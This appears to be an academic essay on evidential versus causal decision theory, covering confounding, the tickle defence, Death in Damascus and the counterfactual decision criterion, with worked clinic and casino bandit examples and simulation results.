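Many evidentialists would deny that the clinic's EDT adviser represents their view. They would say that a thoughtful adviser who knows why the raw recovery rates differ doesn't treat those rates as her own expectations. Even *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023), which presents the smoking lesion as typical of the problems where CDT does better, remarks that EDT needs careful modelling there.

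Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes a naive EDT from a sophisticated one. His example is a smoking lesion problem with a gene in place of the lesion and figures from a study of 1,000 people. Naive EDT uses the study's figures as they stand and recommends not smoking. Sophisticated EDT compares smokers with non-smokers separately among people with the gene and people without it. Within each group, cancer is equally common among smokers and non-smokers, so sophisticated EDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. An agent who can't find out whether she has the gene might condition on her urge to smoke instead.

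In this reply, the evidentialist rejects a premise of the proofs, the part of Assumption 1 that ties an EDT agent's beliefs to the observational means of the whole population. The evidentialist argues that those means may be correct for a stranger picked at random but wrong for an agent who knows more about herself. Neal draws the same distinction in his account of Newcomb's problem, using one symbol for an outside observer's probabilities, which may come from past frequencies, and another for the probabilities of the person choosing. He treats agreement between the two about the predictor's accuracy as a separate condition of the problem. The evidentialist can say that the corresponding condition fails in the smoking lesion.

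I think the evidentialist is right that EDT doesn't require an agent to ignore what she knows. If she uses that knowledge, agents with different information may choose different acts. Theorem 1 then no longer covers EDT, and the current proof that CDT does at least as well no longer works.

It can be repaired by giving CDT the same information. Let Z be what an agent knows about herself before she acts, and suppose that changing her decision rule would not change Z. Among agents with the same Z, each theory again recommends a single act, and CDT recommends the one with the highest E[Y_a | Z=z]. Theorem 2 then applies within each group, and so to the average over all groups. Better information can help EDT do as well as CDT, but EDT cannot outperform a CDT agent who has the same information.

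The evidentialist also has to know what to condition on. Suppose that smoking does cause cancer, by leaving tar in the lungs. Among people with equally tarred lungs, smokers and non-smokers would then get cancer equally often, just as they do among people with the same gene. The statistics could be identical in the two cases. Yet holding the gene fixed gives the right advice and holding the tar fixed makes smoking look safe, because the gene is a cause of smoking and the tar is an effect of it. Vassend argues that sophisticated EDT in effect imitates CDT by conditioning on confounders, and that if both sides may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the two theories no longer differ.

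In the clinic, an adviser who knows that age is the confounder still can't compare the treatments from the records. She would need to compare patients of the same age, but the physicians choose strictly by age, so the records never contain both treatments at the same age. She needs an experiment or some knowledge of how the treatments work.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which the agent's probabilities don't come from a survey, so a badly chosen reference population cannot be at fault. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John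 is certain that he will decide the same way every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

If the prisoner doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 90%. If he does, this could be the second round, in which a red light is weaker evidence of tails because he may have rigged it himself. The probability of torture is then about 87%, if he gives equal weight to every red light he might be looking at. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he cares enough about avoiding torture. Under CDT, he should keep his dollar because the coin has already landed. If every prisoner in his position paid, the captors would torture just as many of them, and the prisoners would have less money.

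Isaacs and Levinstein think this vindicates David Lewis's complaint that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". For readers who think memory loss spoils the example, they suggest a version with twins who are sure to choose alike. They also admit that the result depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and on that view paying does not make torture any less likely. EDT's advice would plausibly also change if it required an agent to still favour an act after learning that she had decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that requirement, partly because it sometimes rules out every available act.

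## When the two theories recommend the same act

In a generalized bandit with correct beliefs, CDT earns more than EDT only if the two theories choose different acts. Any of several conditions ensures that they choose the same act. The strongest is that nothing connects the act with the hidden state. Under weaker conditions, a connection exists, but the agent knows enough to account for it, or it is too slight to change which act ranks highest. The theories can also agree and both do badly, as in the casino described in the next section.

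### When nothing confounds the choice

There is no confounding if the act is independent of the potential rewards. Learning which act someone took would then tell you nothing about how she would have fared under any of them, and the two means are equal for every act:

E[Y | A=a] = E[Y_a | A=a] = E[Y_a]

The first step holds by consistency, since agents who took a received Y_a. The second uses the independence, which makes those agents a fair sample of all agents with respect to Y_a. EDT and CDT therefore assign the same value to each act and rank the acts the same way, whatever the payoffs are.

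If acts are chosen independently of the hidden state, for example by a coin toss, the recorded mean reward for each act matches its interventional mean, even though the hidden state may strongly affect the reward. When the clinic's physicians gave treatment 0 to a random fifth of their patients, age still decided who recovered, but the recovery rates in their records matched the interventional means of 40% and 30%. People who choose for themselves seldom meet this condition, because what draws them to an act often also affects its outcome.

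### When the agent can see the right context

Suppose the agent observes some facts Z before acting. The act and the hidden state may go together in the population as a whole and yet be independent among people with the same Z. The two steps above then work within each group:

E[Y | A=a, Z=z] = E[Y_a | Z=z]

Pearl's back-door criterion helps find such a Z in a causal graph. A back-door path connects the act to the reward and starts with an arrow pointing into the act. In the clinic, one such path runs from treatment back to age and then to recovery. Z meets the criterion if it includes nothing that the act affects and blocks every back-door path. Some variables in the graph may be unobservable, as *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) notes, provided the calculation doesn't need them.

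Suppose a clinic has the same treatments and ages as before, but its physicians look only at whether a patient is in the younger or the older half. They give treatment 0 to a random 10% of the younger half and a random 90% of the older half.

| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 80% | 60% |
| Older half | 0% | 0% |
| All patients in the records | 8% | 54% |
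| If everyone took the treatment | 40% | 30% |

Treatment 1 looks 46 points better in the pooled records because nearly everyone who got it was young. But treatment 0 is better in the younger half, and neither treatment works in the older half. EDT and CDT therefore rank the treatments the same way for an adviser who knows which half her patient belongs to. She doesn't need the patient's exact age, even though recovery depends on it, because the physicians didn't use it to choose treatments.

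In a real hospital it is hard to find out what information the physicians used to choose treatments. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) advises researchers to look for factors that might have influenced those choices, and to discard variables that lie between treatment and outcome. It also advises them to check that treating one patient doesn't use up another's treatment, and that treatments with the same name are the same in practice. Otherwise "the reward this patient would get from a" has no single value, and the step from Y to Y_a fails.

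The adviser also has to know the context of the patient in front of her. If she can't tell which half he is in, she can still average the rates for the two halves. CDT weights them by the size of each half, which gives 40% for treatment 0. EDT weights them by each half's share of the people who got the treatment, which gives 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 0% = 8%. So the two theories can disagree even when a hospital has all the data that CDT needs.

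At the other extreme, an agent who knew her whole hidden state would know what reward each act would bring her. Sjölander remarks that distinguishing causal from evidential utility makes little sense for a single agent. By consistency, an act brings her the same reward whether she chooses it or someone imposes it.

But more knowledge doesn't always make the theories agree. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a planet where two genes make people short. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Muggsy knows he is short. He would dislike smoking, but he dreads cancer.

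Suppose that 10% of people carry the smoking gene and 10% carry the cancer gene, independently, and that people are short exactly when they carry at least one. Suppose also that 80% of people with the smoking gene smoke, as do 20% of everyone else. In the whole population, 10% of both smokers and non-smokers have the cancer gene. Among short people, 27% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers have it, because a short person who lacks the smoking gene must have the cancer gene, and not smoking suggests that they lack the smoking gene.

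EDT therefore recommends smoking if Muggsy fears cancer enough, while CDT recommends against it. If he had never learned his height, both would recommend against it. Height is a common effect of the two genes. Causal modellers call such a variable a collider, and it blocks the path it lies on until someone conditions on it.

### When the bias is too small to matter

The theories can put different values on every act and still rank the same one first. To see how far apart the values are, split the population into the people who took a and the people who didn't:

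E[Y_a] = P(A=a) E[Y_a | A=a] + P(A≠a) E[Y_a | A≠a]

Subtracting this from the observational mean, which is E[Y_a | A=a], gives the bias:

E[Y | A=a] − E[Y_a] = P(A≠a) (E[Y_a | A=a] − E[Y_a | A≠a])

The bracket compares how well the two groups would do if everyone took a. In the original clinic, where treatment 0 goes to the oldest fifth, none of those who got it recovered, while half of the others would have recovered with it. The bias for treatment 0 is therefore 0.8 × (0% − 50%) = −40 points. For treatment 1 it is 0.2 × (37.5% − 0%) = 7.5 points. The factor P(A≠a) keeps the bias small for an act that almost everyone takes, but not for a rare one.

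EDT chooses the same act as CDT if every act's bias is smaller than half the gap between the best and second-best interventional means. The best act's observational mean then stays above the midpoint between those two means, and every other act's observational mean stays below it.

Suppose some of the clinic's physicians give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of their patients, the rest give it to a random fifth, and patients are assigned to physicians at random. The interventional means are still 40% and 30%, so half the gap between them is 5 points.

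| Patients whose physician chooses by age | Records, treatment 0 | Records, treatment 1 | Larger of the two biases | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 30.75% | 4 points | Treatment 0 |
| 20% | 32% | 31.5% | 8 points | Treatment 0 |
| 25% | 30% | 31.9% | 10 points | Treatment 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 37.5% | 40 points | Treatment 1 |

With 10% of patients affected, the bias is within the limit and the theories agree. With 25%, the bias is over the limit and EDT switches to the worse treatment. The 20% row shows that EDT can still choose the better treatment when the bias is over the limit, since treatment 0 keeps a lead of half a point.

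The direction of the bias matters too. When treatment 0 went to the youngest fifth, its recorded recovery rate was 60 points too high, and EDT chose the right treatment on the basis of that inflated rate.

In the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, the difference in payoff between the two acts is tiny compared with the payoff that depends on the hidden state. A slight correlation between smoking and the lesion, or a predictor barely better than a coin toss, is therefore enough to make evidential and causal decision theory recommend different acts.

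The consistency step also has an odd consequence for CDT. When an agent updates on having taken an act, her credences about what would happen if she took it collapse into evidential probabilities. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sees this as a problem for the whole debate, at least when causal theorists state their view in terms of counterfactuals.

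In the original clinic, a CDT adviser who learns that the physician gave her patient treatment 1 should expect a 37.5% chance of recovery, which is EDT's figure. But she should also think that treatment 0 would have given him a 50% chance. Updating on the act removes the disagreement between CDT and EDT only about that act, but choosing requires comparing it with the alternatives.

### When agents know their own inclinations

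Suppose an agent knows her inclination I, and that her act depends only on I and on noise that has nothing to do with the hidden state. Among people with the same inclination, the noise alone decides who takes a, so

E[Y | A=a, I=i] = E[Y_a | A=a, I=i] = E[Y_a | I=i]

This is the back-door condition again, with the inclination as the context. The noise is essential because without it nobody would act against her inclination, and the left side would be undefined for every act but one.

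Suppose the pharmacy in the original clinic mixes up the two treatments for a random 2% of patients. In the pooled records, the recovery rate is 3.8% under treatment 0 and 37.3% under treatment 1. Among patients for whom the physician intended treatment 1, the rate is 50% for those who got treatment 0 by mistake and 37.5% for the rest. An EDT adviser who knows what the physician intended will choose treatment 0 for these patients, and so will a CDT adviser.

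Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used a similar idea in the early 1980s to defend EDT. The "tickle defence" is named after a thought experiment that Huttegger (2023) retells in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In it, you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when Newcomb's predictor has filled the opaque box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money.

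Real choices rarely come with such a signal. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute called a "metatickle", a proposition T that describes her own beliefs and desires. A lesion or a gene can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that favour smoking. Khan derives the result from this premise in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023). C denotes the common cause, and S denotes the state the agent cares about.

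1. P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C). Given her beliefs and desires, the common cause makes no further difference to her act.
2. P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A). Independence runs both ways, so her act is no evidence about the common cause.
3. P(S | T, A) = P(S | T). The act was evidence about the state only by way of the common cause, so now it is no evidence about the state either.

In the smoking lesion problem, suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it feel an urge to smoke. Someone who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the lesion, whether or not she smokes. With the payoffs given earlier, smoking is worth $109,000 to her and refraining $108,000. For someone without the urge, smoking is worth $893,000 and refraining $892,000. EDT therefore recommends smoking to both of them.

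*Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's conclusion that EDT gives correct prescriptions to a decision maker who "monitors" the relevant parts of his deliberation. Jeffrey reached a similar view without mentioning common causes. He thought an agent should act on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when she nearly knows what she will do.

The defence assumes that slips between what an agent resolves and what she does are unrelated to the lesion. If people with the lesion give in more often than others who have also resolved not to smoke, then giving in is evidence of the lesion, even for a woman who knows exactly what she had resolved. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* makes the general point that evidentialists need a further constraint on what agents believe about their own slips. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, describes a predictor who considers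 both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow through on it. Even if she knew her inclination, her choice would still be evidence about what was predicted.

David Lewis had a different objection. He accepted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted a theory that also applies to people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other causes. Huttegger answers that every theory of choice is demanding (CDT, for example, requires the agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships), and that theorists should compare the best version of each. That reply is fair if the aim is to compare ideals, but an official who promotes EDT among ordinary people has to account for those who misread their own urges.

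### Whether deliberation can do the work

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how an agent comes to know the beliefs and desires she will act on. Brian Skyrms modelled the process, and his results counted against their views.

In Newcomb's problem, let k be the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box, minus its probability given that she takes both. Under EDT, taking one box is better by 1,000,000 × k − 1,000 dollars, so it looks better as long as k is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the agent shifts her probability towards whichever act currently looks better, and that k shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

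For illustration, let k = 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly split. From there she moves towards taking one box, and k falls as her confidence grows. When x has dropped to about 0.03%, k reaches 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If x fell any lower, taking both boxes would look better and she would drift back. So she stays there, almost sure of taking one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of it.

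Eells responded by giving the agent an urgency to decide, which would push her out of such standoffs. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of her preferences about outcomes, and that adding it therefore creates a new theory rather than a better version of EDT.

Huttegger's own model keeps Skyrms's first assumption and replaces the second. As the agent learns about herself, k shrinks regardless of how sure she is of what she will do, and it keeps shrinking when the acts look equally good. She may lean towards taking one box for a while. Once k falls below 0.001, taking both looks better even if some correlation remains, and she ends up certain of taking both, as CDT recommends.

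This shows that an evidentialist can reason her way to two boxes, but the model assumes that the correlation fades. Huttegger accepts that it may not, because an agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she will ever find out by thinking. In Huttegger's terms, such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", because something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses influences her choice. This is a sizeable exception, since it is natural to picture the predictor in Newcomb's problem as having such superior knowledge.

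### Death in Damascus

In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem, Death keeps an appointment book with a place for each victim, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Tereza meets him in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Khan uses a version in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1 from the payoff.

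| Where Death will be | Tereza stays | Tereza flees |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 9 |
| Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, staying has an evidential value of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and fleeing has 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. So EDT recommends staying.

It is hard to get a stable answer from CDT. Let s be Tereza's probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10s to her and fleeing is worth 9 − 10s, so fleeing is better when s is below 0.45. As she becomes surer that she will stay, s falls and fleeing looks better, but as she then leans towards fleeing, s rises and staying looks better again.

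Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, have her deliberate until the two acts look equally good and then flee with the probability she has reached. Khan puts that probability at 47.4%, but the payoffs above and a 99% accurate prediction give about 44.9%, because 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.449 = 0.45. Khan's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Khan then runs Huttegger's model on the problem. Under EDT, staying is worth ten times the probability of Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and fleeing is worth 9 minus ten times the probability of Aleppo given that she flees. So the acts are equally good when these two probabilities add up to 0.9. In what Khan considers a plausible version of the model, the two probabilities move towards each other at the same speed, so their sum never changes. Tereza starts with 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so staying looks better throughout and she ends up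 certain of staying. If she had started with 0.01 and 0.80, she would have ended up certain of fleeing.

Newcomb's problem has a different result because the comparison there depends on the difference between two probabilities, which always disappears as the correlation fades. Tereza would reach Joyce's answer only if the two probabilities changed unevenly, and at exactly the right speed relative to how fast she changes her mind. Khan calls such a reconciliation "forced".

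How much this counts against the evidentialist depends on which causal theory she is supposed to match. The simplest one leaves Tereza going back and forth, so it gives no verdict to match. It is also unclear whether this decision problem is a generalized bandit, since Death's book might have named a different city if Tereza had used a different way of deciding.

### Leaving a computer alone

According to an article by Vassend in *Ergo*, EDT can't properly model some everyday choices, however carefully we condition on confounders. For example, someone with no technical skill owns a computer that usually works well, and there is no repair shop nearby. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and any tinkering will make it less likely to work, so she should leave it alone.

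Under EDT, the two premises can't both be true if "won't change" means that the probability of a working computer given that she leaves it alone equals the overall probability. The overall probability is a weighted average across everything she might do, so it is lower than the highest probability in that average unless she is certain not to tinker. Suppose the computer works with a probability of 95% if she leaves it alone and 60% if she tinkers, and she thinks there is a 20% chance she will tinker. The overall probability is 88%, so under EDT leaving the computer alone counts as an improvement. Conditioning on confounders doesn't help, because the same arithmetic applies within any group of similar owners. Under CDT, the baseline is the undisturbed computer, so both premises can be true.

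EDT still gives the right advice here, because 95% is more than 60%. Vassend objects to its reasons, since people often draw this conclusion without precise probabilities, and a complete theory should explain why the act is best. An evidentialist could reply that doing nothing is better than each alternative, and that we don't need a baseline to see this.

### Choices as interventions

Another way to make the theories agree is, in effect, to define a choice as free of confounding. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that agents who regard themselves as intervening can use EDT's formula and get CDT's advice. As Stern reconstructs the argument, the agent conditions on her decision to smoke, not on the smoking itself, and treats the decision as an outside cause of the smoking. The Causal Markov Condition, a standard axiom of causal graphs, implies that such a cause is independent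 of everything it doesn't affect. The decision is therefore no evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking. It also recommends that Muggsy not smoke.

An agent may well doubt that she is intervening, especially if a predictor has been right about everyone else. The interventionist can answer that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so the agent should set aside the possibility that she isn't making one.

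Stern finds two gaps in the argument, one of which concerns agents who have evidence about the effects of their own choice. For example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because the main alternative explanation for their weight is a dangerous genetic condition. Even a decision with no prior causes would now be evidence about whether her baby has the condition. If she decides to smoke, the genetic explanation becomes less likely, although smoking does not remove the condition.

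The other gap concerns agents who are unsure how the world works. Suppose a woman gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, her chance of deciding to smoke and her chance of having the lesion are both 80%. On the second, both are 20%. Her decision is independent of the lesion on each hypothesis. But deciding to smoke supports the first hypothesis, so the probability that she has the lesion is 68% if she decides to smoke and 32% if she decides not to.

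Stern's remedy is to require that, just before an agent makes a genuine choice, she has the same chance of choosing each option. In the example, both hypotheses would then give her a 50% chance of deciding to smoke. Her decision would support neither hypothesis, and the probability of the lesion would stay at 50% whatever she did. Stern argues that a constraint of this kind can solve both problems, but doesn't settle whether to accept it. It would exclude many ordinary choices, because genes, upbringing and personality incline people one way or the other all the time. If the lesion makes a woman 90% likely to smoke, she isn't making a genuine choice by this standard, so the advice doesn't apply to her.

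Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, keeps the ordinary notion of choice but rethinks causation. Lewis held that something counts as objective chance only if knowing about it should guide a person's degrees of belief. Price wants to treat causation the same way, so that a relation counts as causal only if beliefs about it constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses. The two theories are then the objective and subjective faces of "the same practical coin".

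In Newcomb problems where the predictor's success seems supernatural, Price recommends taking one box and concluding that causation works strangely there. In more realistic problems he sides with the causal theorists and argues that evidentialists should too.

Price expects both camps to call this a verbal trick. The complaint has some force in the clinic case, because a randomized trial would still contradict the records, and an adviser who relied on the records would still lose patients, whatever she called her beliefs.

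| Condition | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The act is independent of the potential rewards | Both theories give every act the same value | The hidden state influences the act |
| The agent knows a context that blocks every back-door path | The same value for every act within each context | She doesn't know her context, nobody in it takes one of the acts, or it includes a collider that opens a new path |
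| Every act's bias is below half the gap between the two best acts | The same best act, though the values may differ | Confounding is strong, or the best acts are nearly equal |
| The agent knows her inclination, and only unrelated noise can make her depart from it | The same value for every act given the inclination | She misreads her inclination, or her slips depend on the hidden state |
| Deliberation wears down the correlation between act and state (Huttegger) | Both theories take two boxes in Newcomb's problem | Hidden influences on the choice remain; Death in Damascus |
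| Only interventions count as choices, with equal chances for each option (Stern) | EDT's formula gives CDT's advice | Agents whose genes or habits incline them towards one act |
| Causal beliefs by definition constrain the credences EDT uses (Price) | The theories cannot conflict | It leaves the difference between records and trials as it was |

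## Rules that take the agent's own inclination into account

EDT and CDT can recommend the same act and both do badly. Each theory ranks acts by a single average that pools people with different inclinations. If an agent's inclination is correlated with the hidden state, the agent can do better by taking it into account. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show this with a casino example in which such an agent wins 45% of the time, while followers of EDT and CDT win 30%.

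### The greedy casino

In a later version by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, the casino arranges its slot machines in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. Its researchers have found that sober gamblers are drawn to the quiet machine and drunk gamblers to the blinking one, though neither group is aware of this. Free drinks keep half the gamblers drunk. The first machine a gambler reaches is blinking half the time, whether or not she is drunk, and she can play it or switch to the other machine in the pair.

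The casino then buys machines that detect whether a player is drunk, and sets the chances of winning as follows.

| Gambler and first machine | First machine pays | Neighbour pays | Gambler's inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, first machine quiet | 10% | 50% | First machine |
| Sober, first machine blinking | 50% | 10% | Neighbour |
| Drunk, first machine quiet | 40% | 20% | Neighbour |
| Drunk, first machine blinking | 20% | 40% | First machine |

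Each row describes a quarter of the gamblers, and in every row the gambler is inclined to play the machine with the worse odds. The odds depend only on the row and the machine she plays, not on how she came to play it, so the casino is a generalized bandit.

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the situation, and the observational mean is 15% for each machine. EDT is therefore indifferent between the machines. If everyone had to play the first machine, they would win (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time. The win rate would also be 30% if everyone had to play the second, so CDT is indifferent too.

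The law in this story requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor, pay them to play a randomly chosen machine and find a rate of exactly 30%. The casino passes, although its ordinary customers win half as often.

An indifferent gambler's win rate depends on how she breaks the tie. If everyone plays the first machine, or everyone tosses a coin, they win 30% of the time. But a gambler who concludes that the machines are equally good, and so plays whichever one she is inclined to play, wins 15% of the time.

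### The best act for each inclination

Suppose a gambler notices, just before she plays, that she was going to choose the first machine. She is equally likely to be sober in front of a machine that is not blinking or drunk in front of one that is. The first machine would pay her (10 + 20)/2 = 15% of the time, and the second (50 + 40)/2 = 45%. For a gambler who was going to choose the second machine, the two figures swap places.

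So if all gamblers play the machine they were not inclined to play, they win 45% of the time, which is the best they could do even if they knew their row of the table. They don't need to know whether they are drunk, or even that drunkenness is relevant.

The general rule is:

Counterfactual decision criterion: for each inclination i, choose the act a with the highest E[Y_a | I=i]

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced the rule in 2015 as the "regret decision criterion", because it compares how the agent would fare by following her intuition and by going against it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use the newer name.

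The criterion sometimes favours following the agent's inclination. In the earlier example of a disease with two strains, each of two drugs cures one strain, and following CDT cures half the patients. If a physician's hunches always match the strain, the criterion recommends following them, and if they never do, it recommends the other drug. All the patients recover in both cases, so a hunch that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right, and only a hunch unrelated to the strain is useless.

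On average, the criterion never does worse than CDT. Let a* be the act that CDT recommends.

1. Among agents with inclination i, the best act earns at least as much as a*, so max_a E[Y_a | I=i] ≥ E[Y_{a*} | I=i].
2. Weight both sides by how common each inclination is, and add them up:

Σ_i P(I=i) max_a E[Y_a | I=i] ≥ Σ_i P(I=i) E[Y_{a*} | I=i] = E[Y_{a*}]

The left side is what the criterion earns and the right side is what CDT earns. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee reach the same result by observing that a rule that ignores inclinations is a special case of one that uses them, because it prescribes the same act for every inclination. Always following the inclination is another special case, so the criterion can't do worse than that either.

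The two sides are equal when a* is a best act for every inclination. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out that this happens when nothing confounds the choice, because an inclination then carries no information about the reward. It can also happen under heavy confounding. In the original clinic, treatment 0 is at least as good whatever the physician intended, so a rule that uses the intention does no better than CDT.

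In a second version of the casino, which Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call "Paradoxical Switching", each rule recommends a different strategy. Gamblers inclined towards the first machine would win 40% of the time on that machine and 60% on the second. Those inclined towards the second would win 30% of the time on the first machine and 15% on the second. The two inclinations are equally common.

| Success rate if everyone follows the rule | Greedy casino | Paradoxical Switching | Clinic |
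|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 15% | 27.5% | 30% |
| EDT | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| CDT | 30% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Counterfactual decision criterion | 45% | 45% | 40% |

In Paradoxical Switching, the first machine has the better record (40% against 15%), so EDT recommends it to everyone. The second machine does better under random assignment (37.5% against 35%), so CDT recommends that one to everyone. Each recommendation is wrong for half the gamblers.

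### Recording an inclination and then overriding it

Applying the criterion in the casino requires knowing four averages. Records of natural play supply two of them, but not the two for people who go against their inclinations.

With only two acts, arithmetic fills the gap. The interventional mean of act a is the average of its inclination-specific means, so for the other inclination b

E[Y_a | I=b] = (E[Y_a] − P(I=a) E[Y | A=a]) / P(I=b)

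In the greedy casino this comes to (30% − 0.5 × 15%)/0.5 = 45%. Anyone with both the customers' records and the inspectors' results could have worked out how to beat the machines without a new experiment.

With three acts, the same subtraction gives the average payoff across the other two groups, but not the payoff for each group. Suppose a casino has three machines, each the favourite of a third of its customers. The first machine pays out 30% of the time under random assignment, but only 10% of the time for customers who favour it. The other two groups must then average 40% on it. Both groups might win 40% of the time, or one might win 80% of the time and the other never, and the advice to each group depends on which is true.

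Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, saw a basic obstacle here. Having chosen one act contradicts taking another, so they concluded that no experimental set-up could reproduce both the evidence and the act. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's method of stopping people just before they act gets round this by timing. Its steps are:

1. Let the agent settle on an act, and record it as her inclination.
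2. Stop her before she acts.
3. Pick an act at random and have her take it.
4. Record the reward under both the inclination and the act.
5. After enough rounds, give each new agent the act with the best average for her inclination.

The inspectors could have done this by asking one extra question. Suppose they recruit 400 gamblers, ask each which machine she was about to play, and toss a coin to decide which she does play. If the results match the true odds, they are:

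| Was about to play | Coin picks first machine | Coin picks neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 15 wins in 100 | 45 wins in 100 |
| Neighbour | 45 wins in 100 | 15 wins in 100 |

Each column adds up to 60 wins in 200, the 30% that satisfied the inspectors. If they had compared the rows, they would have seen that gamblers win three times as often when they play against their inclination.

### The simulations

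Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea by comparing three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. The algorithm estimates each machine's payout and how uncertain that estimate is, draws a plausible value for each machine, and plays the machine with the highest draw. The first version ignored inclinations, and the second kept separate estimates for each inclination. The third also kept separate estimates but started with the records of gamblers who had followed their inclinations, so it had to learn only the two average payouts for going against them. It also gave extra weight to whichever machine was ahead.

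The researchers averaged results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. They measured regret against an imaginary player who could see who was drunk and which machine was blinking.

| Average regret after 1,000 rounds | Greedy casino | Paradoxical Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclinations | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Separate estimates for each inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Separate estimates and records of natural play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

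The first row is close to what the payout tables imply. In the greedy casino, a player who ignores inclinations loses 15 percentage points a round, or 150 wins in 1,000 rounds, and practice doesn't reduce the loss. In Paradoxical Switching, someone who always plays the neighbour can expect to lose 75 wins, and someone who tosses a coin 87.5. The algorithm's loss of 83.6 is between these because it needs many rounds to tell a machine that pays 37.5% from one that pays 35%.

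Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination. Starting with old records saves roughly ten more wins. In these simulations, though, every player could read her inclination perfectly, and its relation to drink and lights never changed.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee ran the greedy casino again with a different algorithm, which plays the machine whose payout could plausibly be highest given the results so far. The standard version's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They prove that a version that keeps a separate tally for each inclination has regret of at most a constant times K√(T log T) after T rounds with K acts, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

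They also state that on some bandits, every algorithm that ignores inclinations loses at least 0.5 per round. They give the greedy casino as the example, but the loss there is only 0.15. The disease with two strains is a valid example if the physician's hunches always match the strain, because using them cures every patient and ignoring them cures half.

### A manager worth asking

The criterion extends to a series of decisions in which the agent also sees the current state. In an example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, a store manager checks each day whether the stock is full or empty and decides whether to reorder. An operating error that nobody records occurs on 90% of days. On those days, reordering is the better decision if the stock is full, and holding off is better if it is empty. On the other days, the reverse is true. The error also influences the manager, who always leans towards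 the worse decision. Price swings turn good results bad and bad results good on 10% of days.

A profitable day is worth 1 and an unprofitable day 0, and each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. A store that made a profit every day would therefore score 10.

| Policy | Profitable days | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the manager's inclination | 10% | 1 |
| Reorder exactly when the stock is full | 82% | 8.2 |
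| Do the opposite of what the manager intends | 90% | 9 |

The second policy is the best one that ignores the manager. It makes the right decision on the 90% of days with an error and the wrong one on the rest. Prices reverse the outcome on a tenth of the days in each group, so the policy succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of days. Doing the opposite of what the manager intends is always the right decision, so it fails only when prices reverse the outcome.

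The set-up is artificial, since few stores profit from reordering when their shelves are full, but it separates two gains that are easy to confuse. Taking the decision away from the manager raises the score from 1 to 8.2, and continuing to ask what he would have done adds the remaining 0.8.

In a simulation of 5,000 ten-day episodes, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the manager's intentions kept losing profitable days at a steady rate. Even the best such policy loses an average of 0.08 a day, which adds up to about 4,000 profitable days out of 50,000. A version that recorded his intentions learned to do the opposite of what he intended.

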